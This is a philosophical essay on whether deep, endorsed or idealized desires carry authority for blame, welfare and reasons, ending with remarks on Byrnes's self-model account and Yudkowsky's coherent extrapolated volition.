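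Sayre-McCord and Smith accept that robust desires, the ones that survive experience, information and reflection, make a person who she is. Other people care about these desires too, since we choose friends, employees and politicians partly by what they will steadily want. But a desire may be robust because its owner keeps finding good reasons for it, or because of an addiction or a childhood trauma. Sayre-McCord and Smith therefore distinguish the desires that belong to a person from those that should belong to her if she is to be free and autonomous. They also deny that a desire is defective just because it is fragile. They imagine a student who comes home from college a vegetarian and a socialist, then a vegan and a communist, and eventually a meat-eating libertarian. If people at college keep giving her good reasons to reconsider, her changes of mind may show that she is thinking well.

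Saying that a desire has "authority" can mean that it bears on credit and blame, a person's welfare, her reasons for acting, or a helper's reasons for serving her. Depth might be enough to give a desire one of these kinds of authority but not the others.

### Credit, blame and implanted desires

Depth comes closest to being enough to give a desire authority when we assign credit and blame. A landlord, for example, may have distrusted foreigners since childhood. His prejudice affects whom he accepts as a tenant, whom he befriends and which newspapers he believes, and he sees nothing wrong with it. When he turns a family away, he can't plausibly put it down to a passing mood. Most people would blame him more than they would someone who had one ugly thought and was ashamed of it. Disavowing the prejudice wouldn't excuse him either. According to Sayre-McCord and Smith, people who deny being racist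 or sexist may be wrong about themselves, because beliefs they don't recognize can still shape their perspective on the world.

Susan Wolf describes a harder case in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who lets the boy watch him at work. JoJo grows up admiring his father, and when he comes to power he sends people to prison or the torture chamber on a whim. He does what he wants, and on reflection he is glad to want it. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She adds to deep-self accounts the condition that a person be sane, meaning able to recognize and appreciate right and wrong. Some readers will blame JoJo anyway. One reasonable compromise is that his acts show him to be cruel, though he may not deserve punishment for having become so.

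Other philosophers add a condition on a desire's history. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works very hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, until their dean secretly has her brainwashed into values like Ann's. Beth's desire to work is now as central as Ann's, and she endorses it just as firmly. Mele still thinks Beth lacks the autonomy Ann has, so their present desires can't explain the difference. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposes asking whether the person would have resisted the process that produced a desire if she had paid attention to that process.

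These theories have to explain why brainwashing differs from an ordinary childhood. Parents who bring up a daughter to be kind also influence her before she can assess what they are doing. A defender of historical conditions can answer that a decent upbringing develops a child's ability to assess her desires, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's. This difference is real but becomes harder to apply as time passes. Suppose Beth looks back twenty years later and judges her life a good one. Her approval may seem worthless because she is using the values the brainwashers gave her, but Ann also judges her life by values she didn't choose. Christman's question doesn't settle the matter unless he says which Beth would be judging the process, since the old Beth would have objected and the new one may be grateful.

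Frankfurt thinks that a desire's causes don't matter if the person now endorses it. This is easier to believe of Beth twenty years after the procedure than on the morning after it, although her attitude to her work may be the same both times. So depth and endorsement do not seem to be enough even for credit and blame, at least when somebody else has recently produced them.

### Deep desires and welfare

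Arneson's objection applies most directly to welfare. Suppose two men want to count the blades of grass in a field, like the man in Gabriel's example. One started last week, and the other has spent thirty years on it. Helping the second man finish will probably spare him more misery than helping the first. That misery can explain why the help benefits him more, without supposing that a pointless achievement becomes better for someone the longer he has wanted it.

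Entrenchment therefore matters indirectly. If Mara can't get rid of her rivalry with her brother, she may do better to find a harmless outlet for it, such as running, than to spend another fifteen years fighting it. Losing a central desire can also disrupt the other desires and plans that depend on it. These are good reasons to take account of a deep desire, but they also apply to a deep phobia.

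A defender of depth can reply that a person's good must be *hers*. Peter Railton argues in *Facts and Values* (1986) that something cannot be good for a person if it would not appeal to her even when she was rational and aware of what it was like. A similar thought motivates Noggle's account of welfare. Suppose a colleague arranges for Mara to become a judge, which he regards as the highest honour in the law, but she feels nothing about it and would still feel nothing if she knew the job better. It would be strange to insist that he had made her life much better.

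That is a good reply to someone who assesses lives without considering the people who live them. But it shows only that a benefit must connect with something in the person, not that it must connect with a deep desire or that satisfying deeper desires brings greater benefits. If Mara enjoys walking home in the rain, the walk is good for her even though she has little attachment to it.

The reply is also harder to accept when someone's desires have adapted to her circumstances. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill describes a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She wears the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants, and is proud to serve him. Hill asks whether she respects her own moral rights, but we can also ask whether serving her husband is good for her. Suppose she grew up where women had no other way to earn a living or win respect. Her desire to serve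 is central to her life and she endorses it. If that were enough to make serving him good for her, a society could make a restrictive life good for women simply by restricting them early and thoroughly.

Her desire still counts for something. She may have built a marriage and friendships around it, and someone who dismissed it as false consciousness would also be treating her with contempt. Adaptation is often sensible, too. A climber whose heart weakens may give up mountains and come to love birdwatching, and nobody doubts that birdwatching is good for him. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster distinguishes deliberately shaping one's desires to fit what is possible from having them change without noticing. The distinction helps with the climber, but less with the wife, who might have deliberately trained herself to want the only life available to her. For her, it seems more relevant to ask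 what she would want if other lives became available, and what she would lose by changing now.

### Alien desires and innocent whims

Hubin (2003), in *Desires, Whims and Values*, uses the name neo-Humeanism for the view that what a person has reason to do depends ultimately on what she contingently wants or values. Some philosophers who hold this view have tried to limit which desires supply reasons.

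The standard version considers only basic desires, which don't depend on a further end, and holds that they always give a person some reason to satisfy them. Gil, for example, wants to buy a bodybuilding course because he wants the attention of Gwendolyn, who likes muscular men. The course won't work. His desire to buy it therefore gives him no reason to do so, because it depends on a false belief about how to get what he basically wants.

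Hubin has a reply to the objection that people obviously have no reason to act on some of their desires. He thinks that in many such cases they do have a reason, but other reasons outweigh it. In a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200, and the money comes because an accident kills his son. Hubin thinks the man had some reason to make the wish, but other reasons "swamped" it. We can't expect to notice every slight reason that is overwhelmed in this way, just as a passenger in a speeding boat couldn't tell by feel whether a feeble second propeller was pushing against the main one.

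Alien desires are harder to treat like this. An unwilling addict's craving can be both persistent and very strong. If all desires supply reasons in proportion to their strength, the craving might supply the strongest reason of all, and the addict ought to take the drug. A neo-Humean could somehow limit the force of that reason, but Hubin thinks it is truer to the experience to say that there is no such reason. He therefore considers two replacements for the standard view:

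- **The value-based principle:** A person has a reason to do something if, and only if, doing it would promote one of her values.
- **The value-screened principle:** A person has a reason to do something if, and only if, doing it would promote one of her desires or values that does not conflict with her values.

The value-based principle excludes the addict's craving, but it also excludes many ordinary desires. Hubin imagines walking home from a formal occasion in a rainstorm and suddenly wanting to take off his shoes and splash through the puddles. He surely has some reason to do it, since he would sacrifice nothing he cares about, yet splashing in puddles is not one of his values. The same is true of wanting a brownie after smelling a fresh batch. Hubin's brother-in-law's plan to play golf in every county in Illinois may not rest on any of his values either.

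A defender of the value-based principle could say that the man in the rain values spontaneity or high spirits. Hubin rejects this reply because the whim seems to give the man a reason directly, without depending on a more serious commitment. The reply would also be awkward for a neo-Humean, because philosophers who deny that desires supply reasons in their own right often make a similar claim, that a desire matters only when some further principle supports it.

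The value-screened principle keeps the puddle desire because it doesn't conflict with anything he values. The principle treats values as sources of reasons and also as a filter on other desires. The addict's values filter out his craving however strong it is, whereas a strong enough craving could override them if they were only weighed against it.

### Mara and the screen

The principles give the following results for Mara, on the assumption that her values are the things she endorses.

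| What Mara wants | Standard view | Value-based principle | Value-screened principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| To scroll on her phone | Some reason | No reason, unless she values amusement | Depends on what counts as conflict |
| To outdo her brother | Some reason | No reason | Probably no reason |
| To be an attentive friend | Some reason | Some reason | Some reason |
| To walk home in the rain | Some reason | No reason | Some reason |

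The last row is the best argument for screening, since it gives Mara a reason to take the walk even if she has no considered view about walking. Hubin acknowledges that he has not worked out what it is to conflict with a value, and the entry for the phone shows the difficulty. Half an hour of amusement conflicts with Mara's values on an evening when a friend is waiting for her to ring, even though amusement and friendship aren't opposed in principle.

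If a practical conflict of this sort is enough to screen out a desire, then the wish to walk in the rain gives her no reason at all on an evening when the walk would make her late for the call. That seems too strong. She should skip the walk, but she misses something by doing so, and the natural explanation is that the call mattered more. If instead a desire must be opposed to her values by its very nature, the wish to see her brother fail may be screened out, provided she values his happiness. The urge to scroll probably isn't, so it gives her a reason every night. Hubin's principle would then help less than one might hope with people whose trouble is doing too much of something harmless.

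Hubin describes values roughly, without offering a definition, as states that tend to last, remain stable on reflection and explain many of a person's other desires. Mara's rivalry has lasted since childhood, has survived years of thinking about it, and explains her career, so on this description it looks very much like a value. It would then screen her other desires, and could deprive her of any reason to act on a generous impulse to help her brother win a prize. Hubin also describes values as concerns by which we define what our lives are about, which avoids this result because Mara refuses to define her life by the rivalry. His solution therefore needs endorsement, or something close to it, because centrality is not enough.

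Endorsement has its own problem, because the value-screened principle tests desires against a person's values without testing the values themselves. A fanatic who is wholeheartedly committed to driving a minority out of his town might feel sudden pity for a child in one of the families. The pity conflicts with his values, and he regards it as a weakness. On the value-screened principle, it gives him no reason to spare the family. The principle may also discount Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim if Huck's values include the rules he was brought up with.

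Sayre-McCord and Smith judge Huck differently. They think he acts freely in helping Jim because he responds to evidence of the humanity they share, even though he doesn't endorse what he does. They distinguish freedom from autonomy, which requires more. An autonomous person acts on her values, and those values must respond to her reasons. Valuing something means wanting it and believing it to be good. By this standard the fanatic is not autonomous if he keeps his creed whatever he learns. Hubin would probably answer that he is explaining what it is rational for people to do given what they care about, and that the fanatic's plans are immoral but not irrational. That answer is consistent, but most people who appeal to someone's deepest values want to show more than what is rational given that person's concerns.

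Hubin also leaves open what happens when a person's values conflict. Mara values her clients' interests as well as her friends'. If she wants to leave work early to visit a hospital, one of her values supports the desire and the other opposes it, and the principle as he states it seems to exclude the desire. He suggests that autonomous people need to be able to give some of their desires no weight in deliberation, and that they may partly choose which of their concerns will play this role. He doesn't develop either idea far.

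### Reasons to keep a desire

Jonathan Dancy and Derek Parfit have both argued that desires supply no reasons at all. Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, reconstructs the argument from Dancy's version:

1. A desire cannot give a person any reason to keep that desire.
2. If a desire gives her no reason to keep it, it cannot give her a reason to bring about what she desires.
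3. So no desire gives a person a reason to bring about what she desires.

Shemmer accepts the second premise. Suppose Mara wants to play chess, and this alone gives her a reason to play, but she has no reason to go on wanting to. Then she could rationally will the desire away, and her reason to play would disappear with it. But a rational person can't get rid of a reason just by willing it away. So if the desire gives her a reason to play, she must also have a reason to keep the desire.

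Shemmer rejects the first premise instead. In his view, a basic, well-informed desire that a person endorses can give her both a reason to act and a reason to keep the desire. He relies mainly on Bratman's account, in which a person endorses a desire by adopting a policy of treating it as a reason. A man who adopts a child because he wants to be a father, and who endorses that desire, also gives himself a reason to keep wanting to be one. Shemmer compares this to a community that admits a new member with full voting rights. She will presumably vote to stay, so admitting her creates support for keeping her.

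Parfit thinks the first premise is obviously true of some desires. If a person wanted to be in pain tomorrow, he says, that would give her no reason to keep wanting it. Shemmer answers that most people have a policy of ignoring passing desires that would make them suffer later, so they wouldn't endorse this one. He thinks Parfit's intuition comes from considering ordinary people like these, and is weak evidence about an unusual person who did endorse the desire. He must therefore accept that the unusual person might have a reason to keep wanting pain. Readers who find that absurd will see it as a reason to reject his view, and he admits that the debate on this point has returned to conflicting intuitions.

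He has a better answer to the worry that people would have reasons to acquire countless new desires. A reason to keep a desire is not a reason to acquire it. Mara may have a reason to go on wanting to be an attentive friend, but that doesn't give her a reason to start wanting to collect stamps.

Innocent whims cast some doubt on the second premise. If Mara's wish to walk in the rain vanished before she reached the door, she would have lost nothing she had reason to protect. She might even will it away to avoid bothering with an umbrella, and nobody would call her irrational. Perhaps the wish only gives her a reason not to keep it while ignoring it. Shemmer considers this reading and replies that such a reason would never favour taking the walk over dropping the wish. He is right, but some whims may give us no stronger reason than that.

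If Shemmer is right, an endorsed desire has modest authority over whether a person should keep it. This does not answer Arneson, because the reason to keep a desire depends on the desire already giving a reason to act. The argument also applies to the fanatic, who would have a reason to remain a fanatic if he had a reason to pursue his cause, though Shemmer adds that such reasons can be overridden. The argument does not support Mara's rivalry, because she has never endorsed it, however much of her life depends on it.

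### What deep desires ask of a helper

The depth of a desire matters to someone deciding whether to help mainly because of the consequences of ignoring it. Frustrating a central desire may disrupt many of a person's plans, and the person is likely to resent it for years. This is a good reason for caution if the matter is that person's to decide. A doctor with a low opinion of a patient's religion should still hesitate before giving the patient a treatment it forbids.

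A helper may have no reason to serve a desire, however deep and wholehearted it is. Nobody should drive the fanatic to the houses he wants to burn, whether he has hated their occupants for a week or a lifetime. The hired brainwashers can't justify keeping Beth at her desk by saying that she most deeply wants to be there, because they made her want it.

Oppression makes a helper's choice harder. If a charity worker offers Hill's wife only what she now asks for, he may help keep her oppressed, but if he overrides her, he becomes another person who decides how she should live. He could instead offer her training and some money of her own, and leave the decision to her. This is sensible even if he doesn't know what her deepest desires are.

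### Whether "deep" already means important

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "deep". David McPherson holds in *Deep Desires* that when we call a desire deep, we already rank its object as important. On this view, someone who says that she deeply wants to be a good mother is saying that being a good mother matters more than most other things she wants, as well as reporting how persistent the desire is.

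McPherson is probably right about many such remarks. We might describe a man as deeply wanting justice, but it would be odd to say the same of his lifelong wish for a particular brand of biscuit. But people also speak of deep-seated prejudices without meaning that the prejudices are about something important. The word evidently has both uses. If we use it in McPherson's sense, Arneson's entrenched desires needn't be deep, so they don't count against the authority of deep desires. However, we then can't use depth to find out what is important, since we would have to know that before calling a desire deep.

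Experiments on the "true self" suggest that people do something similar when they decide who someone really is. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) report three studies in *Value Judgments and the True Self*:

- In the first, observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad.
- The second repeated this result and found that observers' own moral values affected what they took another person's true self to be.
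- The third found the same tendency whether a belief or a feeling was responsible for the behaviour.

The second result is especially a problem for anyone who hopes to settle a moral disagreement by appealing to a person's true self, because people with opposed values may each conclude that her true self agrees with them.

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* (2018), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found the tendency to see the true self as good among people with a low opinion of humanity, and among participants in Colombia, Russia and Singapore. It therefore doesn't seem to be just an expression of American optimism.

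Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, applies this research to Frankfurt's favourite kind of example. He describes three versions of a case about a woman called Sandra:

| What Sandra feels | What she thinks on reflection | Where people tend to locate her true self |
|---|---|---|
| A craving for heroin | She wishes she didn't crave it | In the wish to be free of the craving |
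| A strong aversion to heroin | She wishes she could use it and fit in with her friends | In the aversion |
| A strong desire to study one subject | She thinks she ought to study another, and wants to stop wanting the first | In the desire, against her reflective judgment |

Sandra rejects what she feels in every version. If her rejection made the feeling alien, people should regard the aversion in the second version as alien too, but Knobe reports that they don't. He concludes that they judge by whether the desire is for something good. The third version removes this influence, because people have no opinion about which subject is better. They then tend to side with the desire that keeps Sandra up at night reading rather than the one she endorses.

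Knobe's essay, a summary for a blog, gives no sample sizes or percentages for these cases, so it is hard to tell from it how strong the tendency is. The third version is also open to another explanation. Sandra wants to lose her interest in the first subject so that she can do what she thinks she *ought* to do, but Knobe doesn't give her reasons for thinking so. Readers may suppose that her parents or the job market are pressing her, in which case they may not be judging her considered view. It would help to know what people say when she rejects the first subject because she has come to find it shallow.

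Even so, the research weakens one common argument for Frankfurt. Most readers agree that the unwilling addict's craving is alien to him, but they may agree largely because the drug is bad for him. Suppose Mara had an urge to practise the violin each evening and wished it gone because it took time from her cases. It would be surprising to hear her say "I am not really like that" about the violin, and many of her friends would suspect that the real Mara wanted to play. Frankfurt can answer that he is explaining what it is to stand behind a desire, whatever people happen to call the true self. That is fair, but he then needs a different argument that standing behind a desire gives it authority.

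Accounts based on depth face the same worry. Mara's partner may believe he is serving her deepest desires when he hides the phone, but if he thinks books are better than phones, he would be inclined to see the real Mara in the moods when she prefers books. One might defend him by saying that the true self is the part of a person that is drawn to what is good. Its desires would then have authority because their objects were good, not because they were deep, and we could ask directly whether ringing a friend is better than scrolling.

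### Valuing and self-image

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, offers a psychological explanation of why people disown some desires and call others their values. In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, he starts from thoughts, which may be attractive or unattractive to the person who has them. Some are about the world, such as how soft a pillow feels. Others include the thinker, such as the thought of oneself lying in bed while one's train leaves.

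Byrnes describes someone who says that he wants to get up but can't because the pillow feels so soft. The feeling of the pillow is attractive to him, and so is the thought of himself getting out of bed. People ordinarily think of themselves as the source of attractive thoughts about themselves doing something, so the man says that *he* wants to get up. The pull of the pillow doesn't involve any thought about himself, so he experiences it as an outside force that interferes with his plans.

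Byrnes proposes that a person values something when she finds both it and the idea of herself doing it attractive. Mara likes looking at her phone, but the thought of being someone who scrolls until midnight repels her. She likes ringing her friends, and she also likes the thought of being someone who does. So she desires both but values only friendship. The proposal also explains why someone may value a thing without ranking it highest, since she can find one idea of herself attractive while finding another more so.

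In Byrnes's account, values don't come from a higher source than urges. He suggests that hunger and the desire for justice both depend on neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and that the relevant cells are probably about a centimetre apart. His explanation of the man in bed is theoretical. He illustrates it with everyday examples but reports no experiment that tests it against the alternatives. If it is roughly correct, a person's feeling that a desire is alien reflects how she thinks of herself when she has it, but doesn't settle whether she should act on the desire.

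Endorsement may also follow self-image, and people often like a particular self-image because others would admire it. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes describes a drive he calls Approval Reward. He thinks it leads people to seek credit and status, and also to take pride in following social norms when nobody is watching. If he is right, a person may sincerely endorse whatever her circle approves of and believe that she worked it out for herself.

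Something like this may explain Mara's wish to feel less sympathy for junior colleagues. At her firm, she may have come to like thinking of herself as a hard-headed lawyer. Hill's wife may be proud of her devotion for the same reason, and the landlord may like to think of himself as a man who protects his neighbourhood. Each endorsement is sincere, but it would be weak evidence that what they endorse is good.

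However, a value isn't discredited just because it began as a way to win approval. Children often learn to share because adults praise them for it, and many of them come to care about the other child. Mara's reaction could show whether she cares about her friend if, one evening, she is about to call and learns that someone else already has and that the friend is in good spirits. If she is mostly relieved, she cares about her friend, but if she is mostly annoyed at having missed her chance to help, she is largely endorsing a flattering picture of herself.

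## Whether the desires of a better-informed self have more authority

Mara's endorsements can rest on mistakes as easily as her urges can. Suppose she is proud of ringing a friend every Sunday because she thinks the calls cheer him up, when he actually dreads them. If she found out, she would stop wanting to make them. Many philosophers conclude that authority belongs to the desires a person would have after such corrections, rather than to her current ones. Replacing actual desires with corrected ones is called idealization. It matters mainly for a person's welfare and her reasons for acting. It is less useful for assigning credit and blame, because Mara acted on the desires she had.

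### From a false belief to an ideal observer

A modest correction can lead step by step to an extreme one, as Noggle shows. He starts from the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. That can't be right as it stands. If he wants a wrench only because he wrongly thinks it will do a certain job, getting the wrench does him no good. But once we make allowance for that, similar cases keep coming:

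1. Cathy would love to have a cat, but she doesn't want one in the house because she wrongly believes she is allergic. It seems that we should go by what she would want if she had no false beliefs.
2. Dave is an unhappy loner who has never thought of getting a cat and doesn't know what good company they are. He has no false belief to remove, so we have to ask what he would want with full information.
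3. Someone may believe her friends when they say that opera would enrich her life, yet have no wish to go until she has heard some. She needs experience as well as information.
4. Some tastes take training, and people who acquire them often say that the thing was worth having all along.
5. A man may be too shy to enjoy being a comedian or too impatient to enjoy being a parent. If he overcame this, he might find either one immensely rewarding.

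The last step causes the most trouble. Noggle might want a life of asceticism and meditation if he became more spiritual, or want to leave philosophy for a business degree if he became more worldly. To say which of these characters is ideal, we would already have to know what is good for him, which the theory was meant to explain. The only neutral course is to include every character he could develop. This leads to an ideal observer who knows everything and has considered each option from the standpoint of every person he might become, including a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi.

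One way to avoid all this is to use only actual desires. Dave already wants company, and a cat would satisfy that desire. Noggle replies that this still relies on a hypothetical, which the word "satisfy" hides. A man who wants a minor political career would get one if he converted to extreme racism and rose through the Ku Klux Klan, but it would be absurd to conclude that such a conversion benefits anyone with modest political ambitions. We could say that only changes for the better count, but then we are again asking what an ideal version of him would be like.

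The desires of a better-informed self seem to have more authority partly because of an imperfect analogy with belief. If there are ideal conditions for finding out what is true, there may seem to be ideal conditions for wanting. But truth is the same for everyone, whereas, in Noggle's words, "what makes you well-off does not necessarily make me well-off". In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raises a related problem for anyone who thinks values depend wholly on people's attitudes. We trust people to judge colours in daylight because daylight helps them see the colours things have. If nothing is valuable independently of what people want, it is harder to explain why some conditions for wanting are better than others.

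A fairly good reply for the early steps is that people want things as they imagine them, and information lets them want or reject the thing itself. Cathy rejects living with a cat because she wrongly believes it would make her sneeze. This reply doesn't help with changes of character, since the monk and the business student may understand both lives equally well. Dale Dorsey argues that theories based on a person's own attitudes do require idealization, but not the kind that most of their defenders propose.

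### One mind and many lives

It is also doubtful that anyone could do what the ideal observer has to do. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), points out that some experiences depend on ignorance. For an Amish farmer who has never known another way of life, having nothing to compare it with is part of the experience. An observer who has already tried city life can't experience that first-hand. Sobel considers having her live each life without remembering the others, then recover all the memories. But she would then remember the farmer's contentment as someone who has also been a nightclub singer, and the memory may not convey what the contentment was like.

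Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what people can appreciate depends on their characters. Suppose Mara's ideal self has to compare life as a judge with life as a nun. She may find the convent dull if she has Mara's present temperament, for reasons that would disappear after a few years there, and she may find the court vain if she has a nun's temperament. If she has no temperament of her own, it is hard to see how she could prefer either life.

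These arguments are weaker against smaller comparisons. Mara can learn a good deal about being a judge by talking to several of them and sitting in court for a month. The difficulty arises when a theory defines her good by comparing all possible lives, because the theory then works only if the comparison has an answer.

### Why listen to an ideal self?

Even if the ideal observer is possible, a person may not care what it prefers. The philosopher Mark Johnston, whom Noggle quotes, says that someone who learns how her evaluations differ from an ideal observer's may reasonably reply "So what?" Suppose that an ideal Mara, after mastering music theory and living two hundred lives, cares mostly about Renaissance choral music. The actual Mara might be interested to hear this but see no reason to go to a choral concert. Noggle also notes that people committed to a value usually assume that an ideal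 observer would share it, so in practice Mara may never have to choose between her own values and the ideal Mara's.

Railton's version of the theory avoids part of this problem, because the ideal self is an adviser and not a model to copy. A person's good is what her fully informed self would want her *actual* self to want. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Lonnie has good reason to listen, because the advice depends on facts about his own body and following it will make him feel better. Similarly, an adviser who knew Mara's ear for music would probably not send her to the concert.

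But this works only if the adviser cares about the actual person's interests. An adviser who loved choral music above everything might want Mara retrained to love it too. Sobel suggests that an adviser with far richer experience might see her ordinary self's life as we see life after severe brain damage, and think it hardly worth living. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Mara, but then we would be using the idea of her good to explain what her good is.

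The philosopher David Lewis (1999) gives a different account in *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay he first published in 1989. He holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He explains valuing as desiring to desire. An addict may want his drug without valuing it, because he doesn't want to want it.

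Lewis's account combines Frankfurt's second-order desires with added information, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. Take Mara's wish to feel less sympathy for junior colleagues. Frankfurt's 1971 account offered no good way to question it. On Lewis's account, we can ask whether she would still have it if she vividly imagined what a junior's week is like. If she wouldn't, then she values being unsympathetic now but wouldn't under ideal conditions. But information doesn't remove the regress objection, since she might imagine the junior's week perfectly well and keep the wish, yet still feel estranged from it. Lewis also concedes that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different.

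Michael Smith (1989) worries about that dependence on our dispositions in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, written for the symposium in which Lewis's essay first appeared. A Berliner who doesn't want to live in Leningrad isn't making a mistake, and it would be absurd for the people of Leningrad to disapprove of him. If caring about justice were like loving Leningrad, it would be just as absurd to disapprove of someone who cared only for himself. Smith therefore explains ideal conditions as deliberation according to valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is to that extent desirable.

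If there are such principles, Johnston's reply no longer works. A person who shrugged at the result would be like someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion. Smith admits that there may be no such principles, in which case either every claim that an action is right is strictly false or we have to revise our idea of rightness. His principles also concern morality, so they don't settle whether Dave should get a cat. On this account, the authority seems to come from the principles, and the ideal self's desires show what follows from them.

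### The tripe case

The move towards the ideal observer began with the assumption that information improves desires. Hubin gives an example in which it seems not to. A woman loves the taste of tripe, but if she were vividly aware that she was eating a stomach lining, she would want never to eat it again, however good it tasted. She has no principled objection to eating it and is only squeamish. She may already know where tripe comes from, and would mind only if she pictured it.

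She seems to have a reason to eat the tripe and none to avoid it. Going by what she would want under ideal conditions gives the opposite result. Hubin calls the desire she would lose a "truant" and the aversion she would gain a "counterfeit". A more cautious theorist might use information only to remove desires, never to add them. That would get rid of the aversion but not bring back the lost desire.

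Railton's adviser might do better here, because she could say that her less squeamish actual self might as well want tripe for dinner. But if the picture in her mind revolts her enough, the thought of her actual self eating tripe may revolt her too. We could also suppose that she gets used to the idea, as medical students get used to blood. But then we need to say how long she should have, and we can't just choose whatever period gives the answer we wanted.

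But vivid information sometimes does show people something they were missing. Another woman loves bacon, visits a pig farm and can't face bacon again. Many people would say she had learned something relevant to what she should eat. Her change of heart may feel exactly like the tripe eater's. To treat the two cases differently, we have to judge that an animal's suffering matters in a way that the look of a stomach doesn't, and we can't get that judgment from how information affects desire.

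Hubin prefers to go by people's actual basic desires, meaning what they already want for its own sake. On this view, Cathy has a reason to get a cat if having one would serve a basic desire of hers, and Dave has one if he wants company for its own sake. No one has a reason to try opera unless it would serve a basic desire they already have. This is tolerable in a theory of reasons, which is what Hubin offers, but harder to accept in a theory of welfare, since a person may be worse off for having missed something she would have loved.

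### Noggle's middle course

Noggle tries to keep the early corrections and avoid the late ones by correcting the desires and beliefs at the edge of a person's web of self while leaving its core alone. Cathy and Dave can both want cats without becoming different people. Noggle himself could not want a monk's life without giving up convictions that make him who he is, so on this account what he would want as a monk has no bearing on his present welfare.

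The question of what a person would want if better informed is also more likely to have an answer if his core concerns stay fixed, because we can then work out what someone with those concerns would want once he had his facts right. Noggle compares asking what he would want as a monk, by contrast, to guessing what he would want after a lobotomy, because it is unclear how much of him would remain. On Noggle's view, we correct a desire to bring it into line with the person's deepest concerns, not to detect some value that an ideal mind would see.

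People also ask what kind of person to become. Noggle regards this as a separate question from what would satisfy their desires, as different as choosing which game to play is from choosing a move in chess. Someone deciding between life as an underpaid social worker and life as a rich drug dealer is asking more than which would satisfy more of his desires. He may decide that one life would be happier for him and the other more worth living.

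Rosati's example of Randy, the lonely follower of Ayn Rand, is a good test of Noggle's proposal. Part of his trouble may be peripheral. He is puzzled that other people find him rude, and if he heard a recording of himself at dinner, he might want to talk less and listen more while keeping his creed. The proposal allows for that. But suppose Randy's creed includes the belief that anyone who is kind to him wants something in return, and that this is false of his sister and most of his colleagues. This is a factual mistake like Cathy's about her allergy, except that Randy has built much of his life on it. Holding his core fixed would protect the mistake for that reason, even though it has done so much damage.

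Noggle can answer that Randy may question the belief from the standpoint of his longing for friends, which is also part of his core. This answer works for Randy, but not for a man just like him who has never noticed that he is lonely. Noggle would probably say that losing the false belief might lead this second man to a better life, but not one that is better for the person he is now. That may be right about a religious conversion, but it is harder to believe when the change would come from learning one true thing about his sister.

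### Choosing how to correct a person

Anyone who appeals to a corrected self has to say which corrections to make, and in what order. Suppose Mara would come to value solitude if she spent a year on a remote island and then nursed a dying friend, but would come to value company if she did these in the reverse order. She could end up with the same information either way, so requiring full information doesn't determine which order to use.

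One option is to use the same procedure for everyone, such as long and calm reflection on all the facts. But people sometimes see the importance of an insult or a bereavement only while they are upset, so preferring the calm view is already a judgment about what matters. Another option is to let Mara decide for herself how to be corrected. But she may be as divided about this as she is about her phone, and she may make mistakes about it. This option also privileges her desires about the procedure over all her others, and Watson thought Frankfurt had failed to justify that kind of privilege. Finally, we could let the corrected Mara choose the procedure. But this is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, since Mele's Beth may well approve of her brainwashing afterwards.

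Even philosophers sympathetic to idealization have raised such worries. A modest response is to accept some vagueness. Mara's better-informed selves might disagree about solitude, but hardly any would choose to scroll until one in the morning every night. She has good reason to trust them over her own mood when they agree. If they disagree, she may have to decide for herself which to follow, which is partly a decision about whom to become.

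### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should aim to satisfy people's idealized desires. He introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, and Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition". The AI would work out what all of humanity would want under several conditions and act where those wishes agreed.

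| Condition | What it means | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| We knew more | Fred knows which box holds the diamond | Added information |
| We thought faster | After another week's thought, he sees a simpler way to reach a banana | Better reasoning |
| We were more the people we wished we were | He has made the changes to himself that he would choose to make | Second-order desires |
| We had grown up farther together | He has matured among other people, not alone | Predicted social influence |
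| Our wishes converge and cohere | The AI acts where the predictions are fairly definite and people broadly agree | Agreement |
| Extrapolated as we wish | Fred's wishes decide which of his desires count | Second-order desires |
| Interpreted as we wish | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself | Wishes about the procedure |

Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. Fred also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being who hates no one. He would still want to be free of hatred even after he stopped believing in celestial beings. If his hatred faded, the thought of the murder would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

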